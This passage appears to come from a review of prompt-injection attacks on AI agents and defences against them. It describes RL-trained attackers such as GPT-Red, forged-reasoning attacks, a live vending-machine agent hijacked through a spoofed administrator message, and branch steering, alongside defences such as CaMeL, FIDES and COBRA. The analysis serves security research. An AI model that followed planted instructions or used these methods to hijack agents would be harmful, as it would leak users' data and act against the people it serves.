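During joint training, an agent may also learn to resist one kind of attack, forget how while it learns to resist another, and then fall for the first kind when the attacker returns to it. To prevent this, ARLAS trains the agent against randomly chosen earlier versions of the attacker. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, because otherwise it could earn reward with old attacks that work only on earlier versions of the agent.

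ARLAS reduced leaks on new tasks from the web environment used in training, but the improvement carried over only weakly to AgentDojo. The attack success rate there fell from 6.3% to 5.4% against the open model Gemma3 12B, and from 1.6% to 1.4% against Qwen3 14B. Both models also completed about one percentage point more of the user tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma only against the latest attacker, its attack success rate was 6.6%. When they trained it only to complete tasks, the rate rose to 8.0%, so practising tasks without attacks seems to have made the agent easier to hijack.

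These results support the method more than they show a strong defence, because the initial rates left little room for improvement and the training runs lasted at most five steps. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) has since extended joint training to a wider range of tools and attack types. Its attacker learns to construct whole tasks that expose the defender's weaknesses.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

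GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on 15 July 2026, applies self-play on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing power as the RL stage of a recent OpenAI production model. They describe it as the largest documented safety training run.

In each attack, GPT-Red could alter only one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It could not alter privileged files, such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. It usually saw the user's latest message and the original text at the place where its attack would go.

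GPT-Red can also test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but it gives GPT-Red more information than most academic attackers have. GPT-Red sometimes receives the defender's whole run, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of text.

GPT-Red tests its drafts with a query tool. It writes a draft to a file and passes the file to the tool, which inserts the draft at the permitted place, runs the defender and returns the results, including comments from language model judges. Because the draft is a file, GPT-Red can edit part of it without rewriting the rest. It can also write a program that tries many variations in parallel.

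Before training GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues checked whether such a tool was worth having. They had an ordinary prompted model attack the defender with direct injections, using a fixed number of queries. The model succeeded more often when it revised its attacks one after another than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the difference grew with the number of queries.

In the inbox case, a round of self-play would start with the training system picking a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending the tax documents to an outside address. GPT-Red tries out drafts and submits one, and the system discards the practice runs. The system then checks that the submitted attack stays within the rules, puts it into the email and lets the defender continue from there. GPT-Red earns reward if the defender sends the documents. The defender earns reward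 for resisting the attack and completing the summary, so it cannot do well by refusing to open emails. RL then updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues studied this process in smaller experiments, again with direct injections. The attacker's success rate rose whenever it found a new strategy and fell once the defender learned to resist that strategy. The attacker began with crude attempts to override the system message and later found more elaborate attacks. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than those trained against a fixed model, even one with the query tool. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

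In early versions with a single defender, the attacker had no reason to learn to probe the defender before choosing a style of attack. Like RL-Hammer, it often settled on one narrow style. Training against many defenders made this less rewarding. Suppose one style works on three of nine defenders. An attacker that always uses it can earn at most a third of the available reward, while an attacker that first probes the defender and then picks a suitable style can earn more.

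In an early run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one defender did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them. Such tailoring seems a sounder source of variety than the rewards for different wording that Wen and colleagues tried, because the attacker gains from a superficial change only if it makes the attack succeed.

Self-play on this scale also needs a large number of tasks. OpenAI already had many for training its models' ordinary abilities, and Wallace and colleagues converted these into attack environments. When the defender calls a tool, the system pauses the run and lets GPT-Red edit a designated part of the tool's output. The converted tasks include web research, email and calendars, software development, and the kinds of functions that outside developers define. In some tasks, GPT-Red had to put its attack in an image. If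 it replaced an image that the defender needed, such as a scanned financial document, the new image had to preserve the facts required for the user's task.

Converting training tasks into attack environments gives the defender practice in the same kinds of work it will do for users. It also lets OpenAI add attack environments as it trains its models on new kinds of work. But the attack environments can only be as varied as the tasks they come from, and an attack that depends on an unusual combination of tools may never come up.

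### GPT-Red against people and working agents

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a public competition. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

The human attacks came from a contest that the security company Gray Swan AI organised in late 2025 with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged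 from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the rules favoured the attackers. Contestants saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters, and ran most models without extended reasoning. But the attack had to work within a single turn, and contestants could not plant further text in response to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit for attacks of this kind rather than an estimate of how often agents are hijacked in practice.

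OpenAI's figure of 13% is hard to reconcile with these results. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35.1% of scenarios, the lowest share for any model, so they must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least that many. In the GPT-Red paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison with people in terms of average attack success rates, so the 13% may reflect how often a typical human attack worked on OpenAI's internal copy of the scenarios. If so, the gap between GPT-Red and the contestants' combined best attacks is smaller than the figures of 84% and 13% suggest. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of situations or types of attack that GPT-Red would not.

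Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 shows more clearly what the training added. Without the query tool, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as the human average, and it did considerably better with the tool. GPT-Red, which had trained with the tool, did better still.

Late in training, GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack, though the paper acknowledges that another team discovered it at around the same time. Contestants in the competition also used fake reasoning, and it had the highest success rate, 4.3%, of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. A trained attacker can evidently arrive at the same effective strategy as people without copying it from them.

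Two other findings from the competition support OpenAI's approach. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of the successful attacks on the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. This suggests that an attacker learns more useful techniques by practising on strong targets, as GPT-Red did. Models of similar ability also differed widely in how well they resisted attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. If so, developers can make a model more robust by training it differently, without waiting for it to become more capable.

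Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless call for defences outside the model as well. One attack template, with only minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attackers also kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate. About 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, or about 60 attempts.

Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs had set up the agent, which talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a close simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false information to make a message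 appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

The vending machine example shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent, even though GPT-Red did not know every detail of the real system. But it is only one case, and few outside attackers would have such an accurate simulation.

Another test used ten data-theft tasks against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker could choose which task to try next and apply what it had learned from the others. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones, using less text. Each attacker had three runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them, but ten tasks are too few to measure that difference precisely.

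### How much GPT-5.6 improved

Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still adapt its drafts, but its weights did not change as GPT-5.6 improved, so this stage was no longer full self-play. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-5.1 is the natural baseline because it had been trained to follow the instruction hierarchy but not against strong trained attackers.

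Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

| Test | Type of injection | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attacks in held-out environments | Direct | 0.05% of attacks succeeded |
| Fake-reasoning attacks from a specialised attacker | Direct | 95.9% resistance, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Indirect | ASR below 4% |
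| Strongest held-out attacks, unfamiliar datasets and coding tasks | Indirect | Resistance from just over 50% to 89% |
| Replayed human attacks from the competition | Indirect | 100% resistance, after correction of one grading error |

OpenAI's announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct injections, or one in 2,000. This figure does not cover attacks that reach the agent indirectly, such as through a planted email. It is also an average across direct injections, and GPT-5.6 failed on 4.1% of the fake-reasoning attacks, a rate about 80 times higher. That was still much better than GPT-5.1, which failed on nearly all of them.

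The indirect tests matter more for the inbox case. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for each target and could use its query tool, and its average success rate per attempt against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack. An attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed in many more than 4% of scenarios.

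The held-out sets were harder. Wallace and colleagues ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded one dataset from each main area, and all of agentic coding, from its training against injections. GPT-5.6 did much better than its predecessors on these sets, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of known attacks, but its failure rate still ranged from 11% to nearly half. Some of these failures may not be real hijacks, because the scoring is noisy and some test cases are ambiguous. Wallace and colleagues note that such errors can prevent any model from scoring 100%.

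The perfect score on the human attacks is weaker evidence, because those attacks were fixed texts that people had written months earlier for other models. Someone attacking GPT-5.6 today would adapt their attacks to it. The trained attacks in these tests all came from GPT-Red or related models. Attackers that other teams have since trained succeeded more often, including the one that Yin and colleagues used against GPT-5.6-Terra.

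The model was tested without the system-level safeguards used in OpenAI's products. Wallace and colleagues point out that this makes attacks look more successful than they would be against the finished product. GPT-Red also had comparatively little training with images or multi-turn attacks, so GPT-5.6 had less chance to learn from attackers who intervene repeatedly, like those in AgentLAB.

A model can also become harder to hijack by losing abilities or refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI reports that its checks found neither problem in GPT-5.6, but it published no figures from them with the announcement.

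OpenAI hopes for a feedback loop in which stronger attackers produce more robust models, which then give the next attackers better practice. But an attacker trained by RL needs some successes to learn from. If only 0.05% of its attempts succeeded, about one in 250 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The query tool, a mixture of weaker and stronger defenders, and a more capable starting model could all raise the success rate. Without them, a future attacker might stop improving, and its low scores would look the same as those of an attacker facing a secure agent.

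## The case for limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even a very low attack success rate leaves some agents hijacked. OpenAI's best published figure for GPT-5.6 is one failure in 2,000 direct injection attacks. If the same rate held for planted emails, someone who got such an email into the inboxes of 100,000 agents could expect to hijack about 50. Supporters of system-level defences therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the agent, and use software outside the model to limit what the agent can then do.

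### Why the NCSC expects no complete fix

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director there. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Developers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text.

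Language models have no equivalent, because they receive both instructions and data as text. Training can teach a model to favour instructions from the right source, but the underlying technology does not separate the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. This is a judgement about how current models work rather than a proof, but it is consistent with the findings of Nasr and colleagues, who broke published defences with adaptive attacks.

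In the NCSC post, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without its powers can trick into using them. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they should design the system as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. If that access would be intolerable, the job may not suit a language model.

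The post also cites a rule from a public discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads something from a person, its permissions should drop to that person's level. In the inbox case, an agent that has read a stranger's email should not be able to open the user's tax documents, because the stranger can't.

The NCSC also recommends making injections harder and logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. Logging may help less against a trained attacker, which can make its failed attempts on a private copy of the agent.

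OpenAI doesn't expect a complete fix either, and it also uses layered safeguards, but it and the NCSC disagree about which layer to rely on most. OpenAI puts much of its effort into making the model resistant enough to be given broad powers, while the NCSC wants developers to set those powers on the assumption that the resistance has already failed.

### Withholding one of three powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that developers can apply without inventing a new kind of agent. It lists three properties:

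- the agent processes untrustworthy input;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three in any one session. The theft in the inbox case needs all three, because the stranger's email must reach the agent, and the agent must be able to open the tax documents and send them.

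Removing any one of the three stops the theft, but each removal limits the agent in a different way. An agent that reads mail only from trusted senders never receives the injection, but it can't help with messages from anyone new. An agent without private data has nothing to leak, which is why OpenAI recommended logged-out browsing to Atlas users where possible. Meta gives the similar example of a research assistant in an isolated browser with no saved logins. An agent that can write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, can read the whole mailbox but cannot complete the theft alone.

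An agent's powers can also change partway through a session. It might browse the open web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That loss has to be permanent, because any planted text the agent read on the web is still in its context.

Memory makes the rule harder to apply. Meta treats a session as new when the agent starts with an empty context, but saved notes can carry a planted instruction into that session, as Yang and colleagues showed in tests. A developer would have to count those notes as untrustworthy input too, so few agents with memory could use both of the other powers under the rule.

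Meta published no test results for the rule and presents it as a supplement to older security principles. The rule targets only the worst outcomes. An agent that satisfies it can still give the user false information, and a user can still approve a harmful action without reading the warning.

*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar restriction, an optional setting that OpenAI released to enterprise, education and healthcare customers in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also switches off file downloads, live connections to other services, deep research and agent mode. An injection in a stored page can still fool the model, but the model has far fewer ways to send anything to the attacker.

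The mode's protection depends on the customer's administrators, who can choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available. OpenAI says most users do not need the mode. Users who turn it on lose access to the agent, the product that long-horizon attacks exploit. A less drastic setting in Codex lets developers restrict network access to chosen sites and kinds of request.

### Planning before reading

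Blanket restrictions either allow or block every use of a power, good or bad. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an isolated environment that permits outgoing email, where a hijacked agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. Other designs therefore let the agent keep its powers, but they control each use.

The best known of these is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Five of the paper's ten authors also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*. CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the agent between two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

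The first model, the planner, sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. In the inbox case, the program would fetch the unread messages, have them summarised and show the user the result. The planner finishes this program before any message is opened.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It stores the messages in a variable whose contents the planner never receives. When the program needs a summary, the interpreter passes the messages to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text. The planted instruction may cause this model to return a bad summary. But the program contains no step that finds or forwards tax documents, and text in an email cannot add one.

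An agent has what security researchers call control-flow integrity if its choice and order of tool calls always follow a plan based only on trusted information. The plan may contain branches, such as "if there is an invoice, file it", and untrusted data may determine which branch the agent takes but cannot add a new one.

CaMeL's interpreter also records which sources contributed to every value, and it can use a policy to check whether a tool may use that value. For example, a policy can stop the agent from emailing private data to someone who has no right to read it, even when the plan includes sending an email.

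Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which they divided the tools among small teams of agents. Without CaMeL, the attack success rate averaged 12.9% across five models. With CaMeL on every agent, it fell to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which 36.1% and 24.6% of attacks had succeeded. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test cannot measure how much protection CaMeL would add to it.

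CaMeL's effect on ordinary work was clearer. On a separate set of professional tasks without attacks, it reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. These experiments used no data policies, so they measure the effect of the fixed plan alone.

To write a fixed plan, the planner must know the format of every tool's output in advance, so developers must document it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* raises a subtler problem with Python, which lets a program change a value's type as it runs or jump elsewhere after an error. This makes it difficult to prove in advance where information can flow.

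Copying only part of CaMeL's design may give little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) added a CaMeL-style check to agents that run commands on a computer, without CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model, and found no measurable gain in security. The paper limits that conclusion to its own adaptation.

### Tracking where each value came from

Information-flow control, a method from conventional computer security, labels data and carries the labels along whenever a program copies or combines it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system in which Microsoft researchers applied the method to agents.

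One label records integrity, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If the agent derives a value z from x and y, the label of z is the join of their labels:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where T ⊔ T = T and any combination that includes U gives U. A summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted. A second label lists who may read the data, and here the join keeps only the people on both lists. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Chris may read another, only Ben may read a text that draws on both.

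Software checks the labels before each tool call. One basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. In the inbox case, even if the planted email isn't detected as an attack, the first policy stops an agent that has read it from making a payment, and the second stops the agent from sending tax documents to the attacker.

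Strict labelling would soon stop an ordinary agent from doing much, because a single untrusted email in its context makes all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, and showing the planner only their names. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time. Its planner can also read a variable's contents, but it is then blocked from taking many actions.

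Costa and colleagues also describe a way to give the planner a little information safely. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planner sees this answer, which is a single bit and too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. An attacker could still make the agent create a false meeting or set the wrong time, but could not make it send an email instead.

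On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a standard attack template hijacked an unprotected agent 152 times. FIDES allowed no hijacks with its policies active and 21 with them off, so hiding the data helped but did not guarantee protection. FIDES also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, from 75% to 59% in the workspace, from 70% to 41% in travel, from 99% to 53% in banking and from 93% to 48% in Slack. The reasoning model o1 did better, which suggests that part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty handling variables.

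Two choices made the security result look better than it might elsewhere. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted whenever AgentDojo contained an attack on it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. After inspecting the apparent successes by hand, they also excluded attacks that the policy permitted or that altered a text without changing the agent's actions. Both choices are reasonable for testing whether the software enforces its policies, but the result does not show whether a company would label its data correctly or how much harm its policies would allow.

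FIDES also controls only direct flows of data. Someone who can watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about the private information that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid almost any visible action once the agent has read private information.

### A refund in twelve steps

In a hypothetical case, a support worker asks an agent to handle a customer's complaint about a damaged chair. The agent should refund what the order record allows, tell the warehouse manager and file the case. The customer has planted instructions in the complaint. The agent uses a fixed plan and a quarantined model, and its policy covers payments and recipients.

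| Step in the plan | What the planted text could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Search the mailbox for the complaint | Nothing, since no model has read it yet |
| 2. Open the complaint | Ask for the company's customer list. **The hijack stops here**, because the planner never sees the request and the plan has no step that sends the list |
| 3. Extract the order number | Give the number of a more expensive order |
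| 4. Fetch that order from company records | Nothing new, but an error in step 3 carries over |
| 5. Fetch the company's refund rules | Nothing |
| 6. Ask the quarantined model whether the complaint reports damage | Cause a false "yes" |
| 7. Continue if the answer is yes, otherwise stop | Steer the agent into paying a refund |
| 8. Set the amount | Inflate it, unless the policy requires the figure to come from the order record |
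| 9. Pay the refund | Ask for payment to another card, which the policy blocks |
| 10. Summarise the complaint | Make the summary false |
| 11. Email the summary to the warehouse manager | Mislead the manager or hijack the manager's own agent, but not add a recipient |
| 12. Save the complaint and summary | Influence a later session, if the file store loses the "untrusted" label |

An unprotected agent that followed the instruction at step 2 could abandon the refund and work for the attacker for as long as the hijack lasted. The protected agent never takes a step outside its plan. The attacker can still affect a refund, a summary and a saved file, and some of those effects could be harmful. Further policies could reduce these effects, for example by requiring that the order in step 3 belong to the person who sent the complaint.

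### Harm inside an allowed plan

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) present a benchmark for attacks like the one in step 8. They call these attacks task tampering because the attacker corrupts the user's task without replacing it. In one of their 90 cases, a platform's order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives false grounds for $1,074.99. The agent was always going to pay a refund, so checking which tool it calls doesn't reveal the attack.

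The attack success rate averaged 17.0% across five unprotected models. Progent, a defence that checks tool calls against a policy written by a language model, reduced it only to 15.4%. CaMeL reduced it to 1.3%, because Zhang and colleagues gave it policies that required amounts, recipients and similar values to come from trusted fields. System-level defences can therefore stop corrupted values, but only if someone has specified which source may set each value. Agents with CaMeL completed only 13.3% of their tasks, compared with 95.3% for unprotected agents, so some attacks may have failed because the agent never reached the action they targeted.

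The experiment also showed why relying on spotting instructions is risky. Zhang and colleagues wrote attacks that sought the same harm in different ways, such as a direct request for the larger refund or a false statement that the record already authorised it. A filter that removes suspicious text cut the success rate of direct requests from 15.0% to 2.4%, but reduced that of false statements about the current situation only from 18.6% to 12.1%.

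Policies are least useful for free text. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm was in text such as the body of an email or a note on how a dispute ended. Software can check who receives a summary and where its contents came from, but not whether it is true.

Steps 6 and 7 illustrate branch steering, which becomes a bigger problem when agents operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this kind of work. Plans have to cover pop-ups, failed clicks and pages the planner has never seen, so they averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included instructions for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

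The adapted system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but that figure counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. Single attempts at the same tasks succeeded 28% of the time.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a benchmark of such attacks and a defence called COBRA. Before the agent sees the screen, COBRA gives each branch a list of the sites, operations and values it may use. Software then checks the requests that leave the computer, since the effect of a click cannot be determined from the click alone. Attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a design with only a planner and a quarantined model, and never against COBRA. The benchmark counts an attack as successful when a harmful action breaks the limits in force, so COBRA's result shows that the software enforces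 its limits, but is weaker evidence that the planner will always set the right ones.

COBRA works best when it has an approved description of what each website can do. Without one, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. In another benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded without such descriptions, and none succeeded with them. However, with the model Sonnet-5 and up to five attempts, an agent using COBRA finished only 38.8% of a set of computer tasks, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent.

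Step 11 can fail even if every agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues had one agent fetch information about job applicants from a database and another send a summary to a coworker. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' information to an outsider. The first agent correctly handled this instruction as data. But a coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the second agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan. Every attack that got past CaMeL in their main test worked this way. They stopped all of these attacks by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

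### Asking the user

User confirmation is the most common safeguard in working products. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, reads files without asking but needs approval for other tool calls. In the refund case, the agent could show the support worker the amount and the card before step 9. This protects the company only if the worker compares the amount with the order record. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without looking, which security researchers call confirmation fatigue.

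*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to argue that earlier studies were unfair to system-level defences. Those studies compared a protected agent that never asked for help with an unprotected agent that acted freely. In sensitive work, the unprotected agent would need permission for every consequential action, whereas an agent with information-flow control needs permission only when an action breaks a policy.

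They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking. With the model o3-mini, the unprotected agent finished 24.3%. Adding labels and policy checks raised this to 35.5%, FIDES reached 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1%. PRUDENTIA's planner has access to the policies, so it can look for a way to complete the task without breaking them.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but a user who overlooks an injection in the email has approved every action that follows from it.

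The AgentDojo figures do not reflect such mistakes, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would catch every harmful request, which meant no attack could succeed. They did measure attacks on two simulated websites, where injections diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. No injection succeeded against PRUDENTIA, and it never had to ask for confirmation. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do both without reading any untrusted text.

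### Fixed attacks and trained attackers

None of these evaluations used an attacker model trained by RL. Costa and colleagues used one fixed template, while Peters-Gill and Kolluri and their colleagues mostly used attacks from existing benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues rewrote some attacks to avoid detection but did not optimise them to succeed. COBRA's attackers know how the system works but cannot adapt to the plan the system has made. Foerster and colleagues came closest to a trained attacker when they used the perception model's calculations to adjust the pixels of an advertisement. The altered image got past their strongest check on what the model reported seeing.

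Fixed attacks are weak evidence of a model's trained resistance, because a different wording may succeed. They are better evidence about a fixed plan, because no wording can add a step to it. If the plan has no step that sends the customer list, an attacker trained to steal the list would score zero on every attempt and learn nothing. If the attacker could also earn rewards for causing a false "yes", a wrong order number or a misleading summary, training would probably push it towards those harms, which the plan allows. It might also find mistakes in the labels, the policies or the interpreter that a standard template would never expose.

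*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence from a persistent attacker, a language model that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds but was not trained with RL. It tried to extract secrets embedded in the system. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Preventing leaks suits such a filter because code can search a reply for a known secret, but code has no comparable way to recognise a false summary.

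## How many steps of a workflow an attacker can control

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends partly on how long it keeps working for the attacker. OpenAI speaks of tens or even hundreds of steps, which could happen in two ways. One planted text might change the agent's goal, and the agent would then use its own abilities to pursue the new one. The Atlas demonstration, which used a single planted email, looks like a case of this. Or the agent might keep returning to the user's task, so that the attacker has to intervene repeatedly to redirect it.

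The two accounts imply different defences. If one text is enough, an attacker needs access to only one email or web page, and the agent's best chance to resist is when it reads that text. If the attacker must keep intervening, they need several places to plant text and perhaps a way to watch the agent, and the defender has many chances to stop the hijack.

### How small failures add up

If an agent follows the attacker's plan at each step with probability p, regardless of what happened before, it completes a plan of n steps with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.95, the agent completes a twenty-step plan 36% of the time and a hundred-step plan 0.6% of the time. Raising p to 0.99 increases the hundred-step figure to 37%. To complete a hundred steps in half of all attempts, the agent would need a p of about 0.993.

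It helps to split p into parts. Let h be the chance that the planted text diverts the agent in the first place, c the chance that the agent carries out a given step correctly, and q the chance that it still holds the attacker's goal at the next step. The attack then succeeds with probability

h × (c × q)ⁿ.

On the first account, q is close to 1. With illustrative values of 0.3 for h and 0.995 for c, a hundred-step hijack would succeed 18% of the time. After the initial diversion, nearly all failures would come from the agent's ordinary mistakes, which limit its work for the user in the same way. Hijacks would therefore get longer as agents became more competent, even if agents grew no easier to divert. On the second account, q is noticeably below 1. If q were 0.95, the success rate would fall from 18% to 0.1%, unless the attacker intervened to restore the goal.

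Real steps are not independent, partly because an agent can retry a failed click. The formula still helps interpret the experiments, because many of them measure h but provide little evidence about q.

### Mistaking planted text for the agent's own reasoning

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a reason why an agent might adopt an attacker's goal and keep pursuing it. The instruction hierarchy relies on tags that mark system messages, user messages, tool results and the model's own earlier reasoning. That reasoning gets special trust because it is meant to guide what the model does next. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the source of text mainly by its style, and that the tags have little effect.

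Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b. The classifier rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning with its original tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as coming from the user. In four models, text written in a user's style but tagged as a tool result scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and no more than 20% as a tool result.

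An attacker can't forge the tags but can imitate the style of the model's reasoning. In one experiment, an agent with access to a file of secrets was asked to summarise a web page. A planted command to upload the file worked in 0% to 2% of attempts against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. When the attacker added forged reasoning in that style, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

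In chat tests of the same technique, the quality of the argument hardly mattered: absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Rewriting the forgeries in a different style, with the argument unchanged, cut their success rate from 61% to 10%. Role confusion also predicted whether ordinary injections without forged reasoning would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a file, the success rate was 2% when the planted command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most.

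This gives the first account a plausible mechanism, because an agent that mistakes the attacker's plan for its own conclusion has no obvious reason to reconsider it at the next step. But the web page experiment ended once the agent had uploaded a file, so it shows that forged reasoning raises h but does not measure q. The classifier also covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

Training can evidently weaken the effect, since GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the fake-reasoning attacks in OpenAI's tests. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences work by memorising known attacks. If that is true of GPT-5.6, fake reasoning in a new style could succeed as often as earlier attacks did.

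### What one planting can achieve

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent can finish an attack by itself. It tested attacks on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in tasks ranging from handling orders and email to reviewing code and analysing data. An automated system used a recording of the agent doing a task normally to design an injection for that task. It planted the text before the agent started again and could not change anything during the run. GPT-Red's attacks are similar in this respect, since each is confined to one tool result or a few files.

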